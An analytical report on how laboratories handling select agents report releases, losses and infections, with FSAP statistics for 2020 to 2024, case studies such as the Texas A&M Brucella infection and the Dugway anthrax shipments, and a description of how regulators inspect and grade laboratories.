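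An event can count as an exposure even if nobody falls ill or proves that the agent reached them. The legal definition, cited in USDA and HHS's *Report to Congress* (2021) on the incidents of 2020, covers any "reasonably anticipated" contact through the skin, eyes, mucous membranes or lungs that may result from a person's duties. But the count leaves out events that the primary barriers contain, however careless the work was.

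### Five years of reports

In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. None of the releases led to illness, death or spread among workers or outside the laboratory. The laboratory recovered the material in one of the nine losses, and the program attributed the other eight to record-keeping.

The table combines the 2020 figures from USDA and HHS with those in the program's next four annual reports. These are the latest annual figures. CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* list includes a document from June 2026, but its newest annual report is still the 2024 edition.

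| Year | Releases, registered organizations | Releases, unregistered organizations | All releases | Losses | Workers who fell ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 69 | 89 | 158 | 13 | 1 |
| 2021 | 71 | 106 | 177 | 8 | 0 |
| 2022 | 63 | 107 | 170 | 6 | 0 |
| 2023 | 87 | 128 | 215 | 8 | 1 |
| 2024 | 83 | 190 | 273 | 9 | 0 |

Unregistered organizations filed 620 of the 993 release reports, or 62%, and their share reached 70% in 2024. The total therefore mainly reflects releases in places such as hospital and diagnostic laboratories, where staff often do not know that they are handling a select agent. The laboratories that FSAP registers and inspects reported 83 releases in 2024, or about one for every three registered organizations. Some of those 83 may have involved work at BSL-2.

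The loss reports mostly reveal bookkeeping problems. In 2020, four of the 13 reports came from accounting errors, and in the other nine, staff had destroyed a sample by mistake, using the proper methods. One loss the Federal Select Agent Program recorded in 2021 was an infected mouse that its cage mates had probably eaten.

### What kinds of incident laboratories report

USDA and HHS also broke down the 2020 releases by type. Registered organizations chose two types in six of their reports, so their column totals more than 69.

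| Type of incident in 2020 | Registered | Unregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment or mechanical failure | 19 | 0 |
| Spill | 16 | 1 |
| Failure of or problem with protective equipment | 13 | 0 |
| Needle stick or other injury from a sharp object | 12 | 1 |
| Handling the agent outside a safety cabinet or similar equipment | 8 | 84 |
| Departure from procedure, policy or training | 2 | 3 |
| Failed inactivation or removal of the agent | 2 | 0 |
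| Animal bite, decontamination failure or escaped animal | 3 | 0 |

Nearly all the unregistered organizations reported that someone had handled the agent without a safety cabinet. The registered organizations reported a wider range of problems, most commonly equipment failure. That is surprising because Ritterson and Casagrande estimated that a fan is much less likely to fail than the person who has to respond to its alarm. This may be because staff report broken equipment more reliably than their own mistakes, since it is hard to overlook and doesn't embarrass any one person.

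Registered organizations classed only two releases as departures from procedure, policy or training. By contrast, procedural errors played a part in more than two-thirds of the infections and escapes in Blacksell and colleagues' worldwide review of 2000 to 2021. The two sources cover different events and laboratories, but the categories probably explain part of the difference. "Needle stick" and "spill" describe what happened, not why. If a researcher pricks her finger while recapping a used needle, which laboratories generally forbid, the report fits naturally under needle sticks. The table therefore doesn't show that staff in registered laboratories almost always followed their procedures.

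### What the absence of illness can prove

Neither of the two workers who fell ill in those five years belonged to a registered organization. One caught *Coxiella burnetii*, which causes Q fever, from infected animals. The other fell ill in 2023 after being cut while dissecting an infected animal in the wild, according to the Federal Select Agent Program.

Registered organizations reported 373 releases and no resulting illnesses. If each release had carried a 1 in 100 chance of making someone ill, the probability of seeing no illnesses would have been only about 2%, so the average risk was probably lower than that. But if the chance had been 1 in 500, the probability of seeing none would still have been nearly half. At roughly 75 releases a year, that risk would mean about one illness every seven years, which might be tolerable for a disease that antibiotics cure, but much less so for one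 that spreads easily between people.

The calculation also applies only to exposures that someone reported. After 224 of the releases in 2024, employers provided health services, such as monitoring, blood tests and antibiotics, to 945 people. Some of these people might have become ill without treatment. A worker who doesn't report a needle stick gets none of this care, so the good outcomes among reported exposures are a poor guide to what happens after unreported ones.

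### How incidents go missing

An incident reaches a national count only if someone notices it, that person reports it, and the institution passes the report on. Manheim, in *Results of a 2020 Survey on Reporting Requirements and Practices*, asked biosafety officers which of these steps fail. Sixty officers completed the survey, which went out on the mailing list of ABSA International, a professional association for biosafety. Of the sixty, forty-one were responsible for at least one BSL-3 laboratory.

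A survey cannot count errors that nobody noticed, but pipetting experiments by Kim and colleagues give an idea of how many there are. At the error rate they measured for experienced volunteers, 1,000 people who each filled one 96-well plate a week would make about 19,000 small errors a year and would not notice roughly half of them. Registered organizations reported 16 spills in 2020. Most of the difference is legitimate, because a droplet that lands inside a safety cabinet is not a release. But a laboratory also cannot report a droplet that lands outside the cabinet if nobody sees it.

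Staff may also choose not to report incidents they notice. Of the 60 officers, 82% agreed that workers understood that reporting protected their own safety, and 82% agreed that workers had significant reasons not to report. Among the officers who identified such reasons, 59% mentioned loss of funding, 51% mentioned loss of a job, about half mentioned social pressure, and about half mentioned the effort of reporting. These are the officers' impressions of other people's motives, so they are better evidence that the pressures exist than of how many incidents go unreported because of them.

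Sixty-three percent of the officers said that the reports staff file do not usually leave the institution. Even among the officers with BSL-3 laboratories, only 34% said they sent reports to a national agency and 29% to a state or local one. The rest were not necessarily breaking the law, since many incidents do not have to be reported outside the institution. But as a result, regulators, researchers and other laboratories that might make the same mistake have no access to most of what institutions know about their own accidents.

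Reporting probably works better for the most dangerous pathogens. One officer guessed that staff reported far fewer than 5% of near misses in general, but perhaps more than 95% for agents such as those on the select agent list. If that is typical, FSAP's count of serious exposures may be fairly complete, but the figures are one person's guess about one institution.

The survey was small. Manheim put the response rate at about 9%, nearly all the respondents who gave a location were in the United States, and none listed a BSL-4 laboratory. Those who replied may have been unusually frank or unusually proud of their laboratories. Manheim suspected that the laboratories with the most relaxed policies were the least likely to have an officer who would answer. If so, the true situation would be worse than the survey results indicate.

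Some incidents are reported to the regulator but left out of its count. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined incomplete inactivation, in which a laboratory treats a pathogen to make it harmless but some of it survives. FSAP initially identified ten such incidents from 2003 through 2015. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) identified 11 more and concluded that the true total was unknown.

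A major reason was that the reporting form did not require laboratories to identify an incident as a failed inactivation. FSAP could not easily pick out these cases, so it did not know how often or why they happened and had little basis for advice on preventing them. Such failures can be dangerous because laboratories ship supposedly inactivated material to colleagues who handle it with fewer precautions.

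FSAP added "inactivation failure" to its form in November 2017, and NIH had added a checkbox for it to its own template in August 2016. The two failed inactivations in the 2020 figures are visible partly because of FSAP's change. It is encouraging that such a small revision fixed a serious gap. A form with fixed categories works well for the kinds of accident its designers had in mind, but this one had been in use for years before an outside auditor pointed out that it left out inactivation failures.

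Workers who distrust their employer can report concerns about select agents confidentially to the inspectors general of the health and agriculture departments, who investigate misconduct and waste. The inspectors general received one report in 2024 and no more than five in any year since 2015, although 8,902 people had approval to work with select agents at the end of 2024. These figures alone don't show whether very few people have serious concerns or whether few know about the reporting systems or trust them.

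### The missing denominator

Even a complete count of incidents would not be enough to compare laboratories, because some do much more work than others. Suppose two laboratories each report four releases in a year, but staff in one spend 2,000 hours at the bench and staff in the other spend 20,000. The first has two releases per 1,000 hours and the second has 0.2, so the second is ten times safer by this measure.

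The Federal Select Agent Program's annual reports do not include hours worked or procedures performed. The nearest substitute is the number of people approved to handle select agents. Registered organizations reported about 7 releases per 1,000 approved people in 2022, when 8,516 people had approval, and about 9 per 1,000 in 2024. But an approved person may work with infected animals every day or enter the laboratory twice a year to service a freezer. The rise could reflect more accidents, more reporting or more work per person.

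The same uncertainty affects the low total for 2020. Judicial Watch's *Records Reveal Safety Lapses, Violations at US Labs* quotes an official count of 193 releases for 2018, compared with 158 in 2020. Laboratories may have become safer in those two years, but the pandemic also interrupted much research.

There is a rough denominator for unregistered laboratories, because they must report each select agent they identify in a sample. The percentages in FSAP's annual reports imply that these laboratories made about 140 identifications in 2022, 230 in 2023 and 360 in 2024. Their releases rose from 107 in 2022 to 190 in 2024, but releases per 100 identifications fell from about 76 in 2022 to 55 in 2023 and 53 in 2024. The number of releases seems to have risen mainly because hospital and diagnostic laboratories came across select agents more often. Someone who looked only at the raw count would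 wrongly conclude that the laboratories were becoming more careless.

This ratio is crude because a laboratory that finds only a virus's genetic material creates little risk of infection, and such findings became more common in 2024. It still shows how much a denominator can change the interpretation.

Canada is better able to calculate exposure rates because it licenses laboratories nationally, so the regulator can at least divide the number of exposures by the number of licenses. That rate would still treat a small laboratory and a large one alike. Canada's 2024 surveillance is more useful for understanding causes. Like the American reports from unregistered laboratories, it identified open-bench work with unidentified cultures as a weakness.

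The review by Blacksell and colleagues cannot give an infection rate, because there is no worldwide record of how much laboratory work took place. Such reviews also include only the infections that someone recognized, traced to a laboratory and wrote up. A country with many cases may have dangerous laboratories, or it may have many laboratories and be good at detecting infections.

Better denominators would require little new paperwork. High-containment laboratories already record who has access to select agents and when, and a regulator could use these records to estimate hours worked. The estimates would be imperfect, since FSAP listed inaccurate access records among its most common inspection findings in 2021. Hours also don't measure risk, and an hour of injecting animals is riskier than an hour of reading plates. A laboratory could improve on them by counting a few hazardous procedures,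 such as those involving needles.

### When more reports are good news

Suppose two laboratories each have 20 incidents in a year. Staff at the first laboratory report 16 of them to the regulator, and staff at the second report four. If the regulator treats the number of reports as a measure of danger, it will send its inspectors to the first laboratory, where people are more open about their mistakes, and treat the second as a model.

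The same problem arises when one laboratory changes over time. If the second laboratory appoints a new director who halves the number of incidents to ten and persuades staff to report 80% of them, the regulator will receive eight reports instead of four, even though the laboratory has become safer.

Something similar probably happened nationally. CDC's *Thefts, Losses, or Releases of Select Agents or Toxins* lists 74 reports involving select agents from February 2003 to December 2006, or about 19 a year, and 28 of those concerned possible losses. *First Ever Biosafety Report Details 199 Mishaps* (Steenhuysen, 2016) says the select agent program reported 199 potential exposures for 2015. Growing familiarity with the rules, and greater attention after several federal laboratories mishandled pathogens in 2014, are more plausible explanations for the increase than American laboratories becoming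 ten times as dangerous in a decade, which is very unlikely.

A rise in reports can reflect better reporting or worsening safety, and a laboratory with a worsening record could use the first explanation as an excuse. The mix of incidents helps to show which is happening, because staff can easily ignore a small spill but find it difficult to hide an injury that needs treatment. If minor reports increase while serious ones stay level, better reporting is the likely cause. If serious injuries increase too, and the amount of work has not changed, the laboratory probably has a safety problem. A single laboratory with two or three serious incidents a year would need several years of data to see the difference.

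FSAP's report for 2024 presents the small number of compliance issues as evidence that most registered organizations comply with the regulations. One would expect low numbers from compliant laboratories, but also from laboratories that report little.

### Reporting standards and the fear of punishment

The strongest reason to standardize incident reporting is that nobody can otherwise find out which safety rules work. A biorisk expert told Hadshar, who reviewed biosafety standards for Arb Research in 2023, that there often isn't good evidence that a particular standard reduces risk, which Hadshar called a "somewhat structural problem". To learn whether a yearly drill prevents exposures, for example, a researcher would have to compare exposure rates in laboratories with and without drills, and the comparison fails if the laboratories define an exposure differently or don't record how much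 work they do.

A common reporting standard would have to define basic terms, because, as Manheim pointed out, "incident", "accident" and "release" can refer to the same event or to different ones. The standard would also have to limit which events must be reported. Several officers said their institutions required reports of every incident, and Manheim worried that such broad rules could discourage reporting by making it seem a waste of time. A short form that covered a few well-defined events and recorded the hours worked would probably produce better data than a long form for everything.

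Even when reporting is mandatory, however, laboratories may withhold reports if they expect to be penalized for them. In 2021, FSAP suspended an organization's registration over repeated inventory discrepancies that had led to reports of lost select agents. The organization corrected the problems and regained its registration within the year. Repeated losses are a good reason for a regulator to step in, but a laboratory manager elsewhere could conclude that it is safer to correct the inventory quietly than to file a report.

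Formal penalties of this kind are rare. In 2024, FSAP did not suspend or revoke any registrations, and it referred one organization for investigation, over its inventory and records. The fears in Manheim's survey were mostly about jobs, grants and the opinion of colleagues, which employers and funders control more than FSAP does. NIH's proposal to accept confidential reports of near misses without using them for enforcement would therefore remove only part of the pressure not to report. One officer said that a shift from a punitive culture to an understanding one had encouraged staff to report, but that they still worried about losing their jobs.

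Regulators can reduce the conflict by punishing concealment rather than the accident. A quarter of the officers thought that legal penalties for failing to report already motivated workers to report, and one of them added that the system had to be nonpunitive for those who came forward. Penalties for concealment work only if a hidden incident has a reasonable chance of being discovered. A ventilation failure leaves a record in the control system, but a researcher who pricks a finger while working alone may be the only person who knows about it.

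## How did serious failures go unnoticed in laboratories that looked compliant?

In 2006, a researcher at Texas A&M University was infected in the laboratory with *Brucella*, a select agent, and the university did not tell CDC for about a year. According to GAO's *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), on February 9 she helped colleagues operate a chamber that turned the bacteria into a fine mist, and then cleaned the chamber. She had a doctorate, had run a BSL-2 laboratory for five years and regularly worked with tuberculosis bacteria under BSL-3 procedures.

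The infected worker took the same precautions against *Brucella* that she took against tuberculosis, wearing a respirator and loose-fitting glasses. Tuberculosis usually infects people through the lungs, but *Brucella* can also enter through the eyes, and investigators concluded that she caught it that way. She had no training in *Brucella* and no approval to work with it. The university regarded her as an escorted helper, but CDC said an escort did not make her access lawful.

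More than six weeks passed before she felt ill, and her doctor first diagnosed flu. She remembered the experiment only after a specialist found an unidentified organism in her blood. A state laboratory confirmed brucellosis on April 16, 66 days after the exposure. The university should have notified CDC immediately. In November, GAO's staff met all the key officials who knew about the infection and asked whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent, but the officials did not mention her.

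The university reported the infection in 2007, after an advocacy group heard about it and demanded the records. CDC then investigated in depth and found unauthorized experiments, missing vials and animals, and blood tests suggesting that several workers had been exposed to *Coxiella burnetii*, another select agent.

CDC had already carried out a routine inspection in early 2006, which GAO dates to February 22 in one passage and to April in another. If it took place in February, the inspectors could not have learned of the infection, because the researcher herself had not noticed it. But they also missed the unauthorized experiments, the people working without approval, and the missing agents and animals, none of which depended on anyone falling ill.

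The university had a biosafety officer, as a regulator would expect, but he was an industrial hygienist who told GAO he had no biosafety training. He was also deputy to the official responsible for select agents, but he did not know what that role required. His report on the *Brucella* infection was dated June 2006 but discussed incidents from 2007, and the university did not explain the discrepancy.

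The dispute over the blood tests shows how a laboratory can keep a clean record without hiding anything. Several workers had raised levels of antibodies to *Coxiella burnetii*. The university reported such results at first, but later argued that the workers might have come into contact with the bacterium elsewhere, since one had previously worked in a clinical laboratory in China. It told CDC that it would count an exposure only when symptoms appeared, and it stopped reporting raised antibodies alone. This definition could leave out the infected people who never show symptoms, who make up about half of all cases. CDC disagreed, but its officials accepted that "exposure" needed a clearer definition.

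### Anthrax that laboratories believed was dead

At Texas A&M, officials knew about the infection and did not report it. In two later cases, the staff believed their material was safe.

In June 2014, scientists in a CDC laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with a chemical to kill them. They put some of the treated material on a culture plate, saw no growth after 24 hours, and passed samples to colleagues in lower-containment laboratories. The plate happened to stay in the incubator, and about a week later a staff member noticed bacteria growing on it. CDC offered antibiotics to the dozens of employees who had possibly been exposed, none of whom fell ill.

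CDC's own investigation found that the main factor was the lack of a written study plan that senior staff had reviewed and approved. The scientists had a result indicating that the bacteria were dead, but their test was too short to support it. If someone had thrown the test plate away on schedule, the laboratory's records would still show a successful inactivation.

The Defense Department made a similar mistake for much longer. Its Dugway Proving Ground in Utah used radiation to kill anthrax spores and supplied them to laboratories that needed harmless material, for example to test detection equipment. Dugway cultured a small portion of each batch to look for survivors, then shipped the rest as dead. In May 2015, a private laboratory in Maryland grew live anthrax from a sample it had received. The department eventually found that suspect shipments had gone to nearly 200 laboratories over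 12 years. When it retested the batches still in stock at Dugway, more than half contained live spores.

A batch can pass such a test and still be dangerous. Suppose that ten live spores remain in a batch and the laboratory cultures 5% of it. Each spore has a 95% chance of being in the untested part, so the test has about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of missing all ten. With 50 live spores, the chance is still about 8%. Spores damaged by radiation may also recover slowly, so a plate that looks clear on the first day may show growth later. A passed test is therefore much weaker evidence that a large batch is safe than it appears to be in a shipping record.

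The many customers who received the material were unlikely to catch the problem, because a laboratory that orders dead spores has little reason to try to grow them. Customers relied on the supplier's paperwork for more than a decade, until one of them tested the contents of a shipment and discovered the problem.

The rules at the time did little to prevent either mistake. GAO found that federal guidance on developing and validating inactivation methods was limited, so laboratories interpreted "validated" differently and some researchers tested their methods more rigorously than others. Two laboratories could both truthfully report a validated procedure when only one had good evidence that it worked. The select agent program defined the term in its regulations and guidance in early 2017. In 2020, the BMBL gained an appendix on inactivation, with advice on tracking shipped samples.

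### Faults outside the routine checks

Two failures in 2007 began in equipment that nobody was routinely testing.

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease appeared on farms near Pirbright in southern England, where several high-containment laboratories worked with the live virus. Investigators found that the site's drains had long been deteriorating, with cracked and leaking pipes, displaced joints and intruding tree roots. They could not be certain of the cause, but they suspected that contaminated waste water had leaked into the soil and that vehicles had carried the virus away in mud. The site did not regularly monitor or test the drains, and GAO reported disagreement over who was responsible for maintaining a key pipe. A laboratory there could have had perfect records for its cabinets, filters and fans while its waste water leaked into the ground.

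Two months earlier, lightning had struck around CDC's new BSL-4 building in Atlanta. The main and backup power both failed for about an hour, which shut down the system that keeps air flowing inward. Builders on a neighboring site had earlier cut a buried cable that grounded the building's electrical system, and CDC's facility managers had not noticed. Nobody was in danger, because the laboratory had not yet opened and held no live agents. But a later investigation found similar damage to the grounding of the building that housed CDC's older BSL-4 laboratories.

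CDC did not routinely check the grounding before the storm, and it introduced a yearly test afterwards. Checklists often grow this way, as people add whatever failed last. A yearly test of how the fans respond to a power cut would still be valuable, but a passing result could become misleading the next day if someone damaged the grounding while digging.

### Routine tests in the wrong rooms

The clearest recent example comes from Northern Ireland's Agri-Food and Biosciences Institute (AFBI), a public body that tests blood and tissue from farm animals for disease at its laboratories in Stormont, near Belfast. From December 2 to 4, 2025, two inspectors from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) visited to advise on renewing the institute's license to hold dangerous animal pathogens. The license had expired a year earlier, but the Department of Agriculture, Environment and Rural Affairs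 (DAERA) had extended it so that work could continue.

The institute looked good on paper. It was accredited to ISO 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories, and the agriculture minister cited this as a reassurance in DAERA's *Statement on the Agri-Food and Biosciences Institute* (2026). The inspectors had come to examine its laboratories at containment level 3, the British counterpart of BSL-3.

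Late on the second day, the inspectors learned that some of the most important work took place elsewhere. An outbreak of bluetongue, a virus that midges spread among cattle and sheep, had just begun, and the institute expected 3,000 to 4,000 samples from about 20 farms. According to HSE's *CEMHD8 Risk Ranking Inspection Report* (2026), it was testing them at level 2, although DAERA's chosen benchmark, the British guidance, required level 3. The inspectors went to see the level 2 rooms the next day. The institute also used those rooms for its regular bluetongue surveillance, so the arrangement was not just an emergency response to the outbreak.

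Staff also told the inspectors that they tested at level 3 for highly pathogenic bird flu and Newcastle disease, two contagious bird viruses that can infect people. The guidance required level 4, which the institute did not have. The tests often detected bird flu, so staff were regularly handling the virus. Neither virus appeared to be on the institute's license. HSE advised the institute to stop this testing immediately.

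The staff who described these arrangements do not seem to have regarded them as a secret. DAERA was also unusually well placed to notice the problem, because it issued the license, enforced the rules and commissioned the tests. It could apparently have found the bird flu discrepancy without a site visit, by comparing the pathogens on the license with the tests it was requesting. Accreditation to ISO 17025 was no substitute for this comparison, because the standard is mainly about whether a laboratory produces reliable results, and a laboratory can identify a virus correctly in a room that is not safe enough to contain it.

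The published documents do not show how long the arrangements had lasted. HSE (2025) warned DAERA in a letter that the bluetongue work could release the virus into the environment. The minister told the Northern Ireland Assembly in April 2026 that there was no evidence of any breach. Later that month, DAERA (2026) said in response to a records request that it held no reports or internal investigations of incidents, breaches or non-conformance involving bluetongue at its laboratories or the institute's since January 2023.

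Nothing in the documents suggests that a virus escaped. But the absence of incident reports is weak evidence of safety, because staff had routinely worked at the wrong containment level and evidently no one had filed a report about it. DAERA also blacked out most of HSE's detailed findings before releasing them, partly on grounds of national security and public safety. Outsiders can therefore learn which rooms the institute used, but very little about how well it trained its staff or how it managed waste.

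Some vets think the bluetongue rule is too strict. Webb (2026), in *'Flying blind' fear as dispute on bluetongue testing rumbles on*, reports that three British veterinary organizations want a new testing procedure. One of their representatives argued that laboratories should be allowed, after assessing local risks, to use level 2 for diagnostic tests that do not amplify the virus. Some laboratories had stopped accepting samples from aborted animals for fear of the regulator, which made it harder to track disease. Even if the vets are right about the risk, a laboratory that ignores a rule it considers excessive is no longer working as its license describes, and the regulator cannot assess the risk because it does not know about it.

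Fixing the problem has taken much longer than finding it. The institute now sends bluetongue samples to the Republic of Ireland and bird flu samples to a specialist laboratory in England. In mid-2026, the Irish Farmers Journal reported that officials hoped to resume bluetongue testing later in the year, after another HSE inspection in August. Neither kind of testing had resumed as of November 19, according to *Northern Ireland continues to send bluetongue samples outside the region* (Tudur, 2026).

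### Allegations at two NIH laboratories

Two recent American cases are harder to judge, because much of the evidence comes from anonymous sources and officials with political interests.

On April 29, 2025, the US health department halted work at the Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick, Maryland, an NIH laboratory that studies Ebola and other dangerous viruses. The office of Representative Elfreth of Maryland referred to reports of safety violations, misconduct and a possible exposure to Ebola. NIH blamed problems with contract staff, and Gizmodo reported that the facility's director had been put on leave.

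The DisInformation Chronicle, an investigative newsletter, alleged that someone had cut holes in a worker's protective suit. *HHS Officially Suspends Research at NIH High-Security Pathogen Lab*, a post on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, reported that a health department official said the person responsible for the incident had lost their job. If the allegation is true, a regulator would not have learned of the danger from the suit's certificate or the worker's training record.

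Accounts differ on who knew and when. A follow-up letter from Maryland lawmakers, published by the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026), dates the incident to March 10, seven weeks before the shutdown. The department's spokesman said it had acted as soon as it found out. The DisInformation Chronicle reported that a new acting director of the parent institute had uncovered violations on his first day. It also quoted an unnamed NIH official who said that previous leaders had known of many problems for months or years.

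These accounts could all be true if managers closer to the laboratory knew about the problems and senior officials did not. But new leaders have a reason to blame their predecessors, and Gizmodo noted that the health secretary had promised before taking office to try to shut down NIH's infectious disease research. In March 2026, the lawmakers were still asking what the FBI had found, when the shutdown had ended and whether any safety procedures had changed. Without those answers, outsiders cannot tell whether the danger came from the laboratory's culture or from a single employee.

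The second case concerns Rocky Mountain Laboratories, an NIH site in Montana with a BSL-4 laboratory. Published accounts say that in November 2025 a sedated monkey bit a worker there, and that a breach of protective equipment may have exposed a worker to Crimean-Congo hemorrhagic fever, which can be fatal. The accounts don't make clear whether these were one incident or two. tdefender's *Experts Warn Lab Leaks 'Surprisingly Common'* quotes NIH's statement on the equipment breach, which said that the employee was isolated immediately and monitored at a specialized medical facility, and that no exposure or transmission had occurred.

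In mid-2026, a whistleblower alleged that the laboratory still had no proper plan for the next such accident. Internal notes on where to take an exposed worker included the words "Must figure out where to go," according to The DisInformation Chronicle's *Whistleblower Documents Highlight Serious Safety Concerns for NIH Virus Lab in Montana*. The outlet's later article, *NIH Rocky Mountain Labs*, said that an exposed worker would first go to a hospital about an hour away and that the laboratory had no suitable quarantine room.

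The whistleblower also alleged that neither a shared room for incoming field samples nor the freezers inside it had locks. The newsletter said that NIH fitted a keypad lock within a day of publication and later sent its own biosafety experts to inspect the site. It also quoted an email in which NIH's head of research wrote that "established biosafety protocols were followed".

The email and the allegations could both be true. Staff can follow every step of a procedure that doesn't cover what happens at the hospital, and a worker can receive good care because colleagues improvised well. A regulator who asked only whether staff had followed the protocol would get a truthful and reassuring answer. However, the allegations come mainly from one newsletter that is openly hostile to the laboratory's leaders. They also appeared while federal authorities were prosecuting virus researchers. *American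 scientists see prosecutions as part of federal campaign against them* (KFF Health News, 2026) describes those prosecutions as part of the reason many in the field felt under attack. NIH's inspectors could settle some factual questions, such as whether a written plan exists, by publishing their findings.

### When inspectors caught the problem

Another laboratory at Fort Detrick, the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases, is the best-known American case in which inspectors found the failures themselves. The CDC inspected it several times in 2019 and then stopped its work on dangerous pathogens. The Frederick News-Post's *Fort Detrick lab shut down after failed safety inspection* reported that all research there was on hold indefinitely.

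The laboratory said the reason was continuing trouble with the equipment that decontaminated its waste water. CDC declined to give a reason, citing national security. A fuller explanation came out when ABC7, a local television station, obtained CDC documents listing violations from the inspections, some of them labeled "serious". One involved a worker who had repeatedly stepped partway into a room without the required respiratory protection while colleagues were working on a primate at a necropsy table.

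The case shows that inspectors can find breaches of procedure as well as broken equipment, even in an experienced military laboratory. It also shows that a laboratory's public explanation can leave out what matters most for judging its practice, since someone who read only the Army's statement would have concluded that the laboratory needed better machinery.

### How each failure came to light

The table gives the person or event that exposed each failure, and roughly how long it had lasted.

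| Case | How it came to light | How long it had lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Texas A&M, unreported infection | An advocacy group demanded records | About a year |
| CDC, live anthrax, 2014 | A member of staff noticed growth on an old plate | About a week |
| Dugway, live anthrax shipments | A customer cultured a sample | About 12 years |
| Pirbright, leaking drains | Cattle fell ill | Unknown, but long enough for roots to enter the pipes |
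| CDC, severed grounding cable | Lightning cut the power | Unknown |
| AFBI, testing at the wrong level | Staff told visiting inspectors | Unknown, but the work was routine |
| Integrated Research Facility, alleged misconduct | Disputed; officials say new leaders found it | At least seven weeks |
| Rocky Mountain Laboratories, alleged gaps in procedures | A whistleblower leaked documents | At least seven months |
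| Army laboratory at Fort Detrick | CDC inspectors | Unknown |

The laboratories' regular compliance reports did not reveal the failure in any of these cases. Chance played a large part in the discoveries. The CDC plate stayed in the incubator, and the bluetongue outbreak began in the week the inspectors came to Stormont. Laboratory staff often had the relevant information long before the regulator did, but asking them would not have revealed the problem with the anthrax shipments or the buried cable, because they didn't know about it either.

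The table can't reliably rank methods of detection, because its cases are a biased sample. It leaves out failures that nobody found, and laboratories that follow their procedures, since they don't make the news. It probably underrepresents inspectors, because newspapers rarely report a problem that inspectors find early and the laboratory quietly corrects. It probably also overrepresents whistleblowers and records requests, which bring a case to the public's attention as well as the regulator's.

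The sample also leans heavily toward public institutions, which have to answer records requests and questions from elected politicians. Commercial laboratories generally do not, so the small number of them among the known cases is poor evidence that they are safer.

Even the durations in the table are biased, because it includes only failures that someone has discovered. Any failure that began 12 years ago and is still going on undiscovered is missing. Dugway's shipments would be missing too if the laboratory in Maryland had trusted the label.

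## How much do inspections add to a laboratory's own reports?

An inspection gives the regulator evidence beyond the laboratory's own reports. The Federal Select Agent Program conducted 196 inspections in 2024, when it had 230 registered organizations. Its inspectors can enter any of these organizations with or without notice, copy records and question staff. How much they learn about daily practice depends on how they spend their time and whether the work they see is typical.

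### Who gets a visit, and how much warning

The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) inspects a laboratory before renewing its registration, which happens at least every three years. Its policy is to make at least one shorter verification inspection between renewals. The table takes its descriptions from FSAP's workshop slides, *Inspections Planning and Logistics* (2018), and its counts from a 2024 FSAP presentation to laboratories. The counts add up to more than the year's total of 198, presumably because some visits served two purposes.

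| Type of inspection | What inspectors review | Number in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal | All the registered space and the records | 83 |
| Verification | All the space, corrections of past problems, some records | 101 |
| Maximum containment | BSL-4 laboratories, every year | 8 |
| New registration or amendment | A new laboratory, or new space and the plans for it | 15 |
| Compliance | Known violations and what the laboratory did about them | 1 |

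Only one visit that year was a compliance inspection. Inspectors seem to have made nearly all the others because a routine visit was due or a laboratory had submitted an application, not because they suspected a problem.

CDC decides how often to visit its laboratories by giving each a complexity score. The score depends on the laboratory's size, whether it holds Tier 1 agents, works with animals, inactivates pathogens or grows them in large volumes, and its compliance record. Each year, CDC inspects the laboratories that score 100 or more. It usually visits the others once between renewals, and that visit is likely to be remote if the site only stores agents or currently has none. APHIS inspects all its laboratories every year. These are reasonable priorities, but the score mostly reflects what a laboratory has registered to do, and the compliance part can only reflect problems that someone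 has already found.

FSAP proposes dates for an announced inspection up to six months ahead. One or two months before the visit, the lead inspector and the Responsible Official start deciding which documents the team will read and whom it might interview. The laboratory learns of an unannounced inspection the day before or the same day.

The program's use of unannounced inspections has varied. According to GAO, it decided in February 2017 to make all verification inspections unannounced. After the pandemic disrupted travel, the Federal Select Agent Program (2022) told laboratories that it was announcing every inspection but would resume unannounced ones soon. As of 2024, verification inspections "may be" unannounced, but renewal inspections, which examine the most, are always announced.

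### What inspectors do on site

Inspectors prepare by reading the laboratory's registration, plans, incident forms and previous inspection reports. They may also look up its scientists' NIH grants and publications. This search is a useful check because a paper written for other researchers, rather than for the regulator, could describe an experiment that the laboratory never registered.

A visit lasts from one day to about two weeks, with up to ten inspectors at the largest sites. It generally begins with a tour of the laboratories and storage areas, where inspectors check vials against the inventory. They also look at ventilation and other supporting equipment, security, and the handling of shipments. The main review of records and any remaining interviews come toward the end. Inspectors use standard checklists throughout. A laboratory can download 37 of these, on subjects from BSL-4 suits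 to training, from the Federal Select Agent Program's *Preparing for Inspection* page and go through the same questions beforehand.

Inspectors may watch people work, but the timing and length of their visits limit what they see. The 2018 slides advise starting inspections after the laboratory's usual opening time and ending them before it closes, which leaves out most evening and weekend work. A laboratory that receives two five-day visits in three years has inspectors on site for about 10 of its 750 working days, or a little over 1%.

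FSAP also asks for the most knowledgeable person to be present for each topic. This makes sense when an inspector needs to understand how a waste treatment system works, but it is a poor way to find out what the newest technician knows, which may be much less. In 2016 Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, reviewed risk assessment in select agent laboratories for FSAP. Sandia's preliminary findings, presented in *Select Agents and Toxins* (2016), drew on interviews with CDC staff and regulated laboratories. The paper noted that most workers did not know what their laboratory's plans said: "ask 3 people, get 3 answers." This is an impression from interviews, not a measurement, but an inspector who spoke only to the person who wrote the plan would be unlikely to notice the problem.

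### How inspectors grade what they find

Inspectors record each departure from the regulations, and the Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) grades it by severity. The table gives examples from FSAP's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, as of December 2020.

| Grade | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Unlikely to pose an immediate threat, but not good practice | No yearly drill; an incomplete self-inspection; inadequate warning signs |
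| Moderate | Could become a threat if the laboratory does not correct it | Staff not following the steps for putting on and taking off protective equipment; no self-inspection at all |
| Serious | An immediate threat, or a sign that the whole system needs work | Staff not following a validated inactivation method; an unapproved person with access to a select agent |

Some of these examples concern conduct, so the grading system can cover unsafe practice that an inspector sees. For the most urgent problems, such as working outside a safety cabinet with equipment that creates a fine mist, FSAP can order the laboratory to stop the activity at once.

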